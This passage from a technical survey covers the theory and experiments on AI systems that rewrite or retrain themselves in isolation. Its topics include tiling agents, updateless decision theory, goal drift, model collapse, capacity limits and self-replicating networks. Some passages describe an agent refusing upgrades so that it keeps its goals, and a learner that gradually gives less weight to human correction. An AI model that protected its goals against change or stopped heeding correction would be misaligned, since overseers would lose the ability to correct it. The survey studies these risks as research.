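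Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. At each step it takes either a good action, with a utility of 1, or a bad action, with a utility of 0, and each version installs the next. With the numbers above, the first 66 versions take the good action and all later versions take the bad one. Discounted to the first step, the utility lost through the bad actions is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is less than 0.01. The agent therefore counts as nearly perfect at the start, even though it gets no utility from step 67 onward. Its world has only one percept, so it is a closed system.

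An agent with a fixed policy could follow the same plan, because a policy can depend on how many steps have passed. The contrast arises because Tětek and colleagues require agents that can't rewrite themselves to meet the standard in every situation, but require self-modifying agents to meet it only at the start. A fixed checker that applied the standard to every version would reject the second version in this example, because the bad actions reduce the value measured from step 2 by 0.9⁶⁵ × 10, or about 0.0106. But the checker would need to know the value of the best available option, and the agent fell short because it couldn't always find that option.

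The decline is faster in agents that discount more steeply. With ε still at 0.01, the limit on the loss reaches the maximum at step 9 if γ is 0.5, and at step 918 if γ is 0.99. Anyone who really cares less about the distant future can ignore the decline, because the whole loss is worth at most ε at the start. The decline matters if the designers added discounting only to make the calculations manageable. Tětek and colleagues leave the case of a fixed lifetime without discounting to future work, but their argument gives a constant limit of ε there, because a loss at any step counts in full at the first step.

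They also study three agents that choose perfectly but start from wrong information. The table gives upper limits on how much each can lose.

| What is wrong | Greatest loss, from any step onwards |
|---|---|
| The utility function is off by up to 0.01 a step (γ = 0.9) | 0.2 out of 10 |
| The predicted probabilities are off by up to 0.01 a step (γ = 0.9) | 1.65 out of 10 |
| γ is 0.9 and should be 0.99 | 87 out of 100 |

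None of these losses grows with time. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function judges every successor by that function, so it passes the error on unchanged. The agent with the wrong γ is stable, although it may give up a permanent benefit in exchange for about seven good steps. If an agent has all four flaws, the losses add up, and only the part that comes from imperfect choice grows over time.

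These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will do this badly. They also assume a strict limit on the size of each error, whereas a real program might make tiny errors most of the time and a large one occasionally. Knowing that its choices are imperfect may not help the agent, because its reasoning about that is subject to the same errors.

### Agents that choose a whole policy in advance

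In the models so far, what happens to an agent doesn't depend on what it would have done in other circumstances, but it can if something predicts the agent's behaviour. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport use the example of counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads.

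Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth an average of ($100 − $10)/2, or $45. An agent that takes the result into account refuses to pay after seeing heads, because paying can no longer gain it anything. It therefore has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss so that it will pay, even though its utility function would stay the same. A similar situation could arise in a closed system if one part of the program predicted another and a digit of π that the program hadn't yet computed served as the coin.

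Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this reason for an agent to rewrite itself. The agent keeps using its starting probabilities and does whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance. It pays on heads without first changing its code.

In UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory, the agent makes a single calculation to choose a complete policy for every situation it might face. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport show that if utility depends only on outward behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification. An equally good policy replaces each self-modifying action with one that looks the same from outside, so that a robot only pretends to solder its own circuits, and includes whatever later actions the modification would have forced. The two policies produce the same outward behaviour and therefore the same utility.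 The condition fails if the environment penalises programs for the language they are written in.

This result doesn't show how one version of an agent can trust another, because a single calculation makes all the decisions. Powerful agents can't work out everything in advance, so they have to rely on later choices they can't yet predict. In UDT 1.0, the agent chooses one action at a time and is uncertain about its other choices, so it can settle on a worse combination of actions. Suppose it has to press either a red or a green button on two occasions, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green only 0.2 × $10 = $2. It therefore presses red both times, so its starting beliefs are enough to give it an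 incentive to rewrite itself as UDT 1.1, which would do better.

The main theorem assumes that such situations don't arise. Under that assumption, it shows that a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. It covers only modifications that fix one other choice and can't force further modifications. Suppose a modification today would force the planner to take the coast road tomorrow. A fairness assumption makes this worth the same as leaving the code alone today and taking the coast road tomorrow anyway. That can't be better than the best combination of choices for the two days. The planner expects whatever it chooses tomorrow to do at least as well as that combination, so it has nothing to gain by forcing the choice.

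The last step needs the strong assumption that the agent, without knowing what it will choose tomorrow, rates that choice at least as highly as it would if it knew. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The agent must also have coherent probabilities about its own probabilities, and the known method for ensuring this isn't computable.

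They expect that the limit on modifications can be loosened but not removed for agents that learn. If a rewrite permanently changes infinitely many later decisions, the agent will never have seen all the consequences, so it can't learn from experience how good the rewrite is.

Updatelessness is also risky for a program that starts with poor beliefs. For example, an agent that stuck to a logical inductor's early probabilities would ignore whatever it later worked out. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* says that UDT "in some senses, does not learn", and describes proposals that let some of the probabilities change. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport want an agent to use new results except where it would have been better to commit in advance, but they have no theorem for such an agent yet.

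### Replacing omniscience with learning

A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, tries to weaken the assumption that the agent knows the value of future choices. It argues that if the agent underestimates that value by at most ε, a self-modifying action can look better than the best alternative by at most ε. The error does not grow in the proof, unlike the losses that Tětek and colleagues found. However, they allowed long chains of rewrites, while this proof keeps the rule that one modification can't force another.

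The manuscript then argues that an agent can learn to estimate the value of its choices from the rewards they bring, so that its average error tends to zero. A closed system would have to produce these rewards itself, for instance by scoring routes in a simulator it had in memory from the start.

An agent's average error can tend to zero even if it makes infinitely many large errors. If an agent made an error of 1 only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would make 1,000 errors in a million steps, for an average error of 0.001. An occasional error does little harm if the agent can choose again at the next step, but the effects of a mistaken rewrite can last.

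The manuscript's main result also requires the agent's action in one situation to be statistically independent of its actions in others. The two button presses may not meet this requirement, because the same program makes both choices. According to the manuscript, the requirement can be dropped if the agent either accepts results that may not be optimal but meet a condition it can check itself, or takes on an obligation to explore. A designer who chose exploration would have to make sure that the agent didn't delete it, as a realistic agent might.

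### Goals that conflict from the start

All these results describe an agent with a single utility function. A real system might start with preferences that don't fit together. Suppose a planner prefers fast routes to cheap ones, cheap routes to quiet ones, and quiet routes to fast ones. No utility function can represent these preferences, and the planner could keep switching from one route to another for ever. It can restore order by dropping any one of the three preferences:

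| Preference it drops | Ranking that remains |
|---|---|
| Quiet over fast | Fast, cheap, quiet |
| Fast over cheap | Cheap, quiet, fast |
| Cheap over quiet | Quiet, fast, cheap |

Each repair leaves the planner coherent but gives it a different favourite option. The repair it makes might depend on something as minor as the order in which it examines its preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that reflection can magnify such small differences, so that two systems that start almost alike end up with very different goals.

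The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argues that an intelligent system would notice and repair serious incoherence in its reasoning. The planner above could do this, since its preferences visibly conflict. But the repair only restores coherence, and all three rankings are coherent. Loosemore's argument is therefore stronger against a breakdown in reasoning than against a change of goals. It also depends on the system finding some sign of trouble, and a reasoner that accepts the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" never meets a contradiction.

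The disagreement about goals depends partly on how closely matched the conflicting preferences are in strength. Suppose the planner drops its weakest preference. If the strengths are 5, 5 and 1, it will drop the same preference even if each figure is slightly wrong. If they are 5, 4.1 and 4, a small error can change which preference it drops, and therefore which kind of route it likes best. Loosemore favoured systems in which a very large number of weak constraints jointly determine each conclusion, so one small error should decide the outcome less often. Nobody has shown how often an AI system's goals would be closely balanced.

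### Whether an AI would agree to improve itself

The legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argues that an AI that wants to preserve its goals may also refuse to improve itself, because it can't be sure that a more capable successor would share them. It faces the same problem as people who build an AI more capable than themselves.

A realistic agent would weigh this risk against the benefit. Suppose its present version is worth 6 by its own utility function, and an improved successor would be worth 9 if it kept the same goals and 1 if it didn't. If *p* is the probability that the goals stay the same, the expected value of the rewrite is 9*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 8*p*. This is more than 6 only if *p* is above 62.5%, so the agent will refuse the rewrite if it thinks the probability is lower.

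Salib's argument gives a reason to expect stability, but only in an agent that recognises the risk. An ignorant agent sees no difference between the successors, and an ε-optimizer may accept a loss that comes late enough. Even an agent that recognises the risk has no reason to refuse a faster program if a fixed checker confirms that it gives exactly the same answers as the old one, because *p* is 1 for that change. A closed system has no outside rivals, so it doesn't need to take risks to keep up with them. It might make only the changes that it can check and then stop, much as a Gödel machine stops rewriting itself when it finds no further proofs.

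### Letting goals change slowly

Ben Goertzel (2024), an AI researcher, accepts some goal change and tries to control its pace. He proposes metagoals, which are goals about how the system's other goals may change. Some metagoals aim to keep goals fixed, and others aim to moderate how they evolve. One of his mathematical tools is the contraction mapping theorem, which applies to a procedure that brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor. Such a procedure settles on a single end point when it is applied repeatedly.

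Suppose each rewrite changes the planner's goals by at most *q* times as much as the previous rewrite did, where *q* is less than 1. If the first change has size *d*, the total change can't exceed

*d* + *qd* + *q*²*d* + … = *d* / (1 − *q*).

If the first change is 0.1, the goals never move more than 0.2 from where they started when *q* is 0.5, or more than 1 when *q* is 0.9. Without such a rule, even much smaller changes can add up to more. A thousand changes of 0.001 in the same direction add up to 1, and further changes can move the goals beyond that.

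The guarantee lasts only as long as the system follows the rule. If the planner can rewrite the metagoal, it could raise *q* above 1 and let each change be larger than the last. A further rule could limit changes to the metagoal, but the planner could rewrite that rule too, unless some rule at a higher level is fixed.

### A criterion that stays still

Koch's requirement that the criterion stay fixed during each judgement applies to all these designs. The realistic agent meets it because it uses its present utility function to judge everything that will follow from a rewrite, including later rewrites. An agent that can't see that far ahead may judge only its immediate successor, which then judges the next one by a slightly different criterion.

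Let a number *x* describe the planner's goal, where 0 means that only punctuality counts and 1 means that only fuel counts. Suppose a planner with goal *x* counts a successor with goal *y* as a loss of (*x* − *y*)², and accepts losses of up to 0.0001. Each rewrite can then move the goal by up to 0.01, so 100 rewrites can take it from 0 to 1. Each planner accepts a loss of 0.0001 by its own criterion, and these losses add up to 0.01, but the final goal is a loss of 1 by the first planner's criterion.

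A fixed checker can prevent this drift if it stores the first planner's goal and compares every proposed successor's goal with it. The goal then never moves more than 0.01 from the original, however many rewrites the planner makes. But the checker would also stop later versions from correcting a mistake in the original goal, unless the correction was smaller than 0.01.

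## What learning theory says

A system can change by training again on new examples, without rewriting any of its rules. If the system is isolated, the only new examples are ones it generates itself. Learning theory is the mathematics of how well a model fitted to a limited sample will do on cases outside that sample, and it gives exact results about what happens when a model is retrained on its own output.

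### Fitting a bell curve to its own output

Suppose a program describes a van's delivery times with a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean). In each round, the program draws *n* random times from the curve, then replaces the curve with the one that makes those times most probable, which is called the maximum-likelihood fit. The new mean is the average of the *n* times, and the new variance is their average squared distance from that average.

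The new variance tends to be too small because the program measures distances from the sample's own average, which is always at least as central to the sample as the old mean. If the old mean is 0 and the program draws 1 and 3, the average squared distance is 5 from the old mean but only 1 from the new mean of 2. In general,

average squared distance from old mean = new variance + (new mean − old mean)².

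The left side is σ² on average, and the last term is σ²/*n* on average. The expected new variance is therefore (1 − 1/*n*)σ², and after *t* rounds it is

(1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ σ².

With 100 samples a round, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds, and about 0.004% after 1,000. The mean also moves randomly, and by the equation above, its expected squared movement in each round equals the variance lost in that round. The curve eventually becomes a narrow spike, typically about one original standard deviation (σ) from where it started.

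The typical run loses more variance than the average. A few runs keep most of their variance, but half of all runs have less than about 13% left after 100 rounds. Statisticians often correct the bias by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which keeps the expected variance constant. Even with this correction, half the runs would have less than about 36% left after 100 rounds, and in the long run almost every curve shrinks towards a point. The average stays constant only because a very few curves become extremely wide.

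The variety in a list of words shrinks at the same rate. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, measure variety by the probability that two words drawn at random differ. If each new list consists of *N* words drawn independently from the old one, this probability falls on average by a factor of 1 − 1/*N* in each round, because two draws from the new list pick the same entry with probability 1/*N* and are otherwise equivalent to two independent draws from the old list. For a list of 100 different words, the probability starts at 99% and falls to about 36% on average after 100 rounds. Eventually the list contains only one word, selected purely by chance.

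Larger samples slow the decline. With 10,000 samples a round, the bell curve's variance takes 10,000 rounds to fall to 37% of its starting value. If the sample size grows fast enough, the expected variance levels off above zero. With (*t* + 1)² samples in round *t*, it never falls below half its starting value. The chance of survival also never falls below half when the risk of a harmful mistake at rewrite *t* is 1/(*t* + 1)². A closed program can draw as many samples from its own model as it has time for, so it can limit this loss of variance without outside data.

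### Model collapse

The term "model collapse" comes from Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who described the effect in *Nature* in 2024. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they distinguish an early stage, when a model loses rare events, from a late stage, when its output becomes narrow and no longer resembles the original data. The bell curve example shows both stages. At first, about one delivery time in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. Once the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, a time that extreme comes up about once in 1.4 million draws, even if the mean hasn't moved, while ordinary delivery times still look plausible.

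*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two causes of model collapse besides limited samples: the model may be unable to represent the data, and training may fail to find the best fit. As an example of the first, suppose delivery times cluster around 20 minutes in town and 60 minutes in the villages. A single bell curve fitted to them peaks somewhere in between, however many samples the program uses. This damage happens in the first round, and later rounds can't undo it because their data contains no trace of the two clusters.

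*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step. It finds that the error from cutting this process short is enough by itself to make the models drift further and further from the original data, even though every round includes some fresh data.

The theory doesn't settle how fast collapse happens in general. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a lower limit on the distance between the original data and the model after *T* rounds of full replacement, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap):

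1 − exp(−*T*² *d* / (128π*n*)),

where *d* is the effective number of dimensions. This can't be right for the simple procedure above. With *d* = 1 and both *n* and *T* at 10,000, the formula gives a distance of practically 1, but on average the bell curve still has 37% of its variance and usually overlaps the original substantially. The result may depend on a different set-up, and the exact calculation is the safer guide for a single curve.

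### Keeping the original data

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) summarises the main division in this literature. If each generation's output replaces the previous training data, the variance shrinks towards zero whatever the model's capacity. If the output is added to the original data, the model remains stable in the long run. (The first claim assumes that the sample size doesn't keep growing as in the example above.)

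The bell curve shows why adding is so much safer. Suppose the program starts with *n* measured delivery times and fits a curve to them in round 1. In every later round, it draws *n* more times from its current curve, adds them to the collection and refits the curve to everything. In round *k*, the new times make up only 1/*k* of the collection, so they move the mean by only 1/*k* as much as before. The loss depends on the square of that movement, so the expected variance is multiplied by

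1 − 1/(*nk*²)

instead of 1 − 1/*n*. The losses now shrink so fast that their total stays small. With *n* = 100, the expected variance as a share of the true variance is:

| Rounds | Replacing the data | Adding to the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 98.4% |

The variance never falls below 98.3% on average, however many rounds follow. A closed system can use this method if it has enough storage and doesn't delete the original data in a later rewrite.

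Bounded damage can still be serious. *The Deterministic Horizon* reports that keeping even 1% real data qualitatively changes the outcome, whereas *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The two results are compatible because a small share of real data can keep errors from growing without limit even when a small share of synthetic data keeps them from shrinking to zero. If one training example in 1,000 comes from a biased model, collecting ten times as much of the same mixture leaves the bias in place.

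The share of original data may even fall towards zero. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that moves part of the way back towards a fixed reference in each round. If it closes 1/2 of the remaining gap, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the gap tends to zero. If it closes 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, the gap only shrinks towards half its original size. The fractions can tend to zero as long as their sum grows without limit. When samples are limited, the sample size must also grow fast enough for the corrections to outweigh the random errors. In a closed system the reference can only be the data stored at the start, so the model can return to that data but not correct any errors in it.

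Another remedy is to add noise. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) proves that suitable noise keeps a model's variance from collapsing, though its practical method only approximates the mathematics. In a closed system, a pseudo-random generator can supply the noise. For the bell curve with *n* = 100, adding 1% of the original variance after each refit exactly replaces the expected loss, but it doesn't stop the mean from wandering. After 10,000 rounds, the mean is typically about ten standard deviations from its starting point, so almost all the delivery times the program produces are wrong, even though they vary as much as they did at the start.

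*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends the theory to several models that train on one another's output. This could describe a single AI system with several learned parts. Each model has an amplification factor, an upper bound on how much retraining multiplies an error in its synthetic training data. In the simplest case, two models each take all their synthetic data from the other. If their factors are 1.5 and 0.5, the product is 0.75, so an error that travels round the loop shrinks to at most 0.75 of its size and the pair returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance. If the second factor is 0.8 instead, the product is 1.2 and a return to equilibrium is no longer guaranteed.

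Wei and colleagues assume that an equilibrium exists and that the models start close to it. They also include real data in every round, so their result applies to a closed system only if stored data replaces it. Even a stable network loses diversity when its models train on shared output.

### A limit on every closed learner

The examples of the shrinking bell curve and word list apply to learners that sample from a model and fit the next model to that sample. The program that taught itself noughts and crosses also learned from its own output, but it used the rules of the game instead of copying how often each move occurred, so repeating the calculation doesn't degrade the result.

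The data processing inequality applies to both kinds of learner. It concerns mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Write *I*(*X*; *Y*) for the mutual information between *X* and *Y*. If *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*).

Let *X* be some fact about the outside world, *Y* the state of a closed system when it starts, and *Z* its state after any number of rewrites. The rewrites use only *Y* and perhaps some random bits unrelated to *X*, so *Z* can never contain more information about *X* than *Y* does. This is the probabilistic counterpart of the bound on new information from computability theory.

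Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be open or closed, and the planner starts with a note about it that has a 90% chance of being right. The note contains about 0.53 bits of information about the bridge. Unless the planner's memory holds other evidence about the bridge, no amount of reasoning or rewriting can make it right more than 90% of the time. But the planner could easily do worse. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of reversing the note, then after 100 rewrites the note is right only about 55% of the time and contains about 0.008 bits of information about the bridge.

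The inequality doesn't require this loss. If the planner stores the note unchanged, the information stays at 0.53 bits forever. A whole system also keeps its information if it stores its original version and can still consult it. An argument that a closed learner must decay because it can't gain information about the world therefore needs another premise, such as a fixed sample size and no stored data.

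The inequality also doesn't prevent a closed system from getting better at using the information it has. Zenil and colleagues give the example of a list with a single 1 hidden among zeros. If the list has 1,024 places, all equally likely, finding the 1 provides 10 bits of information. A program that has looked at half the places has gained 5.5 bits on average, because it has a 50% chance of having found the 1 and gained all 10 bits, and otherwise has 512 places left and has gained 1 bit. The list contained all 10 bits from the beginning, and more computing made them available to the program.

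### Rewrites that outgrow the data

A self-modifying learner can also harm itself by expanding the range of rules it can learn. The main result of Wang and colleagues' *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* concerns this range, or capacity, which they measure by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension of a family of yes-or-no rules is the size of the largest set of cases that the rules can answer in every possible combination of yes and no.

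Rules of the form "a parcel will be late if its address is more than *k* kilometres away" have a VC dimension of 1. For one address, *k* can be chosen to give either "late" or "on time", but for two addresses, no *k* gives "late" for the nearer one and "on time" for the farther one. Rules with two cut-offs, such as "late if between *j* and *k* kilometres away", have a VC dimension of 2. If the rule depends on whether a polynomial in the distance is positive, the VC dimension is one more than the highest power allowed.

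A family that can match any answers will also match accidental patterns. With capacity *K* and *m* independent examples, the difference between a rule's error rate on the examples and its true error rate is at most about

√(*K*/*m*),

leaving out a constant and a term for the chance of an unlucky sample. With 1,000 examples, this is 0.1 if the capacity is 10. If the capacity is 1,000, it is 1, which says nothing, because error rates can't differ by more than that.

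Wang and colleagues prove when a self-modifying system keeps a strong guarantee about learning. The guarantee is that, for any margin of error and any acceptable risk of failure, some number of examples, fixed in advance, is enough for the learner to come within that margin of the best rule in its family, whatever process generates the examples. The system keeps this guarantee if and only if a single finite limit covers the capacity of every family of rules its rewrites can reach.

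If the capacity never exceeds *K*, the formula implies that a sample large enough for *K* is large enough for every version. Conversely, a family with capacity *k* needs a number of examples at least proportional to *k* divided by the margin of error. If rewrites can increase *k* without limit, no number of examples fixed in advance will be enough for every version.

The first direction also assumes that one family of limited capacity contains every family the system can reach. Limiting each family separately isn't enough. Suppose each version of the planner has only one rule, so its capacity is zero, but the planner can rewrite itself into any of a million such versions. With 20 stored delivery records, there are about a million possible sets of answers, so the planner could find a version that matches all 20 records but is useless for the next parcel.

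Wang and colleagues show how a system could cross the limit while following its own standards. The system accepts a rewrite only when it can prove that the rewrite raises its utility, which rewards fit to the stored data and greater capacity. If a slightly larger family of rules that fits the data perfectly is always available, there is always another rewrite the system can accept. Without the reward for capacity, no rewrite would raise its utility once its rule matched every stored record, but by then it might have memorised the records without learning anything general.

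A system can still learn without the guarantee. Neural networks often do well on new cases even when they have far more capacity than they should have for their data according to this theory. Wang and colleagues reply that a single oversized model may do well, but a system that expands its capacity over hundreds of rewrites accumulates risk. The theorem doesn't prove that risk accumulates in this way.

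The paper supports this with two small simulations. In one, a program learned to classify artificial data from 150 training examples and could repeatedly raise the degree of its polynomial, up to 30. A policy that accepted any increase in capacity as long as the training error didn't rise ended with an error rate of 40.9% on new cases. A policy with tests for both capacity and performance on separate data ended at 35.0%, which is about the lowest possible because the simulation flipped 35% of the answers at random.

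The simulation doesn't clearly show that limiting capacity caused the difference. The capacity limit was 31. If capacity is one more than the degree, as it is for polynomials with a single input, that limit would have allowed every polynomial in the experiment, and the test on separate data would account for the whole difference. The comparison also used only five random starts. In the other simulation, the family of rules stayed fixed and the program could only keep training. Stopping early kept the gap between training and test error small, while training for 50,000 steps produced a larger gap that persisted.

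### A checker made of stored examples

The safer policy, which Wang and colleagues call Two-Gate, works as a fixed checker. It accepts a new rule only if the rule belongs to a family of limited capacity chosen in advance and beats the old rule by a sufficient margin on a separate set of validation examples. For instance, if validation error rates are accurate to within 0.03, the checker could require an improvement of 0.07. Even if the old rule's true error were 0.03 lower than measured and the new rule's 0.03 higher, the new rule would still be better by 0.01.

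Designers could store the validation examples in a closed system before it starts. The same examples can test any number of rewrites, provided that nobody used them to choose the family of rules or the margin. Each accepted rewrite lowers the true error rate by at least one percentage point. If a planner starts at 40% and the best rule in its family has an error rate of 30%, it can accept at most ten rewrites before it stops changing its rule. A system that keeps collecting data could raise the capacity limit as its sample grew, but a closed system can't do so safely.

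This guarantee requires the stored examples to come from the same process as the cases the system will face later. If a new road opens the next day, the checker will keep approving rules for the old road network. Data the system generates can't replace the validation set, because agreement with the system's own model isn't evidence that the model is right.

Capacity can also become too small. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang and colleagues describe a learner that responds to both task rewards and human correction, and gradually gives less weight to correction. If each rewrite cut that weight by 10%, less than 0.003% of it would remain after 100 rewrites. The learner might still perform its usual task as well as before, and since no correction arrives in a closed system, nothing would reveal the change until somebody reopened the system and tried to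 teach it.

### An independent signal of correctness

Suppose a learner avoids collapse completely. It has unlimited samples, can represent its predecessor exactly and always finds the best fit. Zenil and colleagues point out that it still doesn't improve. If *Q* is the old model and *R* the new one, the average training loss is

*H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q* ‖ *R*).

*H*(*Q*) measures how unpredictable the old model's output is, and training the new model doesn't change it. *D*(*Q* ‖ *R*) measures how far the new model differs from the old one, and is zero only when they are the same. Perfect training therefore produces an exact copy. Sampling errors will make the new model different, but nothing in the procedure makes it better.

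Zenil and colleagues conclude that a self-improving loop needs a signal of correctness that doesn't come from the model being trained. If the same model generates a change, defines the standard and scores the result, a rising score may show only that the model's outputs have become more consistent with each other. Suppose the planner estimates how long each route takes, picks the route with the shortest estimate and trains its successor on those estimates. If its estimate for the coast road is too low, every successor learns the same error. A program that adds up stored distances can at least show that the coast road isn't shorter.

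The signal doesn't have to bring in new data. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof however confident the model is in it, even if the model generated every theorem and proof itself. The rules of chess provide a similar check for a program that plays against itself. Zenil and colleagues call a loop closed when its training targets, evidence and judgements all come from the same model family. By that definition, a system with a built-in proof checker isn't closed, even if it receives nothing from outside. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out improvement in every isolated system, and they describe their thesis as narrower than a universal impossibility theorem.

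A checker protects only the property it tests. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs in each round, 100 of them are valid, and its successor trains only on those. The successor should produce valid proofs more often, but because it learns from a sample of 100, it can still lose variety and may end up proving the same few easy theorems again and again. The checker would accept all of those proofs. To prevent this loss of variety, the designers would need another fixed test, such as counting how many different theorems from a stored list the system can prove.

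Zenil and colleagues consider the hardest case to be a system that must also improve its own evaluator. The rule for scoring a chess game never needs revising, but a system that investigates an unfamiliar physical process has to decide what to measure and which results to trust. As it rewrites more of those standards, there is less to stop it from mistaking internal agreement for correctness. A fixed evaluator removes that danger but limits the system to the kinds of improvement its designers knew how to test.

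## Models fed their own output

Learning theory predicts that a model loses variety when it trains only on its own samples, and that stored data or an independent check can limit this loss. Experiments on working models support both predictions, but they also show failures that the simple theory doesn't cover. Few of these experiments isolate the model completely, so how relevant each result is to an isolated AI depends on what the model still received from outside.

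### Networks that predict their own weights

A small neural network that computes its own replacement is close to an isolated self-modifying AI. A neural network is a long formula whose adjustable numbers, called weights, determine what it does. *Neural Network Quine* (Chang and Lipson, 2018) describes a network with 20,100 weights. Given the position of any weight, it predicts that weight's value. If every prediction were exact, the network would be a quine, like a program that prints its own source code.

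In a step called regeneration, a program collects the network's predictions for all 20,100 positions and overwrites the weights with them, using no outside data. When Chang and Lipson repeated this step by itself, the weights rapidly shrank to zero. A network whose weights are all zero outputs zero for every position, so it copies itself perfectly but can do nothing else.

A network with a single weight *w* shows how this can happen. Suppose it multiplies its input by *w*, and its input is *w* itself. Each round then replaces *w* with *w*².

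| Starting weight | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.03 | practically 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.001 | 1.002 | 1.03 | 2.8 |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 21 | about 2 × 10⁴² |

A weight of exactly 1 stays at 1, but each round roughly doubles a small deviation from 1, so a weight that starts at 1.001 grows without limit. Weights between 0 and 1 shrink towards zero.

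*Self-replication in neural networks* (Gabor, Illium and Zorn, 2022) found the same three outcomes in larger networks. Each either settled at a fixed point, shrank to zero or diverged. Each network takes its own weights as input, one at a time, and outputs a new value for each. *Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators* (2022) explains that a network counts as an approximate fixed point once it reproduces its weights closely enough.

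An extra correction step can keep the weights away from zero. Chang and Lipson alternated regeneration with ordinary training, which brought the weights closer to the network's predictions of them. The average gap between weights and predictions started at 0.067. Training alone reduced it to 0.040, while ten rounds of alternation reduced it to 0.0065 and kept the weights at a normal size. The correction needs no outside information, because it compares the network only with itself. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) objects that such a network isn't truly self-replicating, since the machinery for training and copying lies outside it. If the system is defined to include that machinery, it is closed, but its procedure for changing itself is fixed.

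The network was also trained only to copy itself. When Chang and Lipson trained it to recognise handwritten digits as well, using 60,000 outside images, it got 90.4% of new digits right, compared with 96.3% for an identical network that wasn't trained to copy itself. Its copying got worse as training continued, because the training procedure favoured digit recognition.

Copying can be exact if the weights take only a few distinct values. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) describes a network that stores other networks as data and reproduces them bit for bit, with every weight equal to −1, 0 or 1. The copying network's own weights stay fixed, like the interpreter in a stored-program computer.

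### Variety that shrinks before scores fall

Language models lose variety in a similar loop, and the usual test scores can be slow to show it. *Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) compared perplexity and entropy. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 30 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, whether or not they are right.

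Zhang trained a small model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and then trained each later generation on data that included text from the one before. The share of generated text rose in steps of 25 percentage points to 100% in generation 4. Over five runs, entropy fell below half its starting value at generation 4 in the median run. At generation 6, perplexity rose above five times its lowest value and stayed there. Entropy fell before perplexity rose in all five runs.

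Zhang repeated the experiment on Wikipedia text with GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. A second version of the loop kept 10% real text in every generation.

| Generation | Entropy, no real text kept | Perplexity, no real text kept | Entropy, 10% real | Perplexity, 10% real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
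| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

In the loop without real text, perplexity improved for two generations while entropy fell. An inspector who looked only at perplexity would have approved those rewrites. But low entropy doesn't always lead to collapse. With 10% real text, entropy fell below half its starting value by generation 2, and the model then recovered.

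Some of the loss comes from the experimenter's sampling settings. In the TinyStories runs, Zhang sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words even likelier. If a model gives "dog" a probability of 80% and "cat" 20%, and each successor learns the sampled frequencies perfectly, this temperature raises "dog" to 88% in one generation and 94% in the next. Zhang also discarded the least likely words once the others made up 90% of the probability, so "cat" would then disappear for good. A closed loop with these settings loses variety even with unlimited samples and perfect training.

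Stored real text can repair much of the damage. Zhang briefly retrained models from different generations on mixtures containing some real text. With 0.5% real text, the generation 2 model reached a perplexity of 64, but the generation 8 model reached only 124. With 10% real text and longer training, both ended near 40. A closed system could therefore recover late if it had stored enough original data, but would have to act early if it had very little.

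Zhang also built a monitor that reduces the share of generated text when entropy falls. It prevented collapse in all five runs. A constant share of 27% did slightly better, with a final perplexity of 10.9 against 11.9, though Zhang chose 27% after seeing the monitor's average share.

### A collapse despite a correct reward

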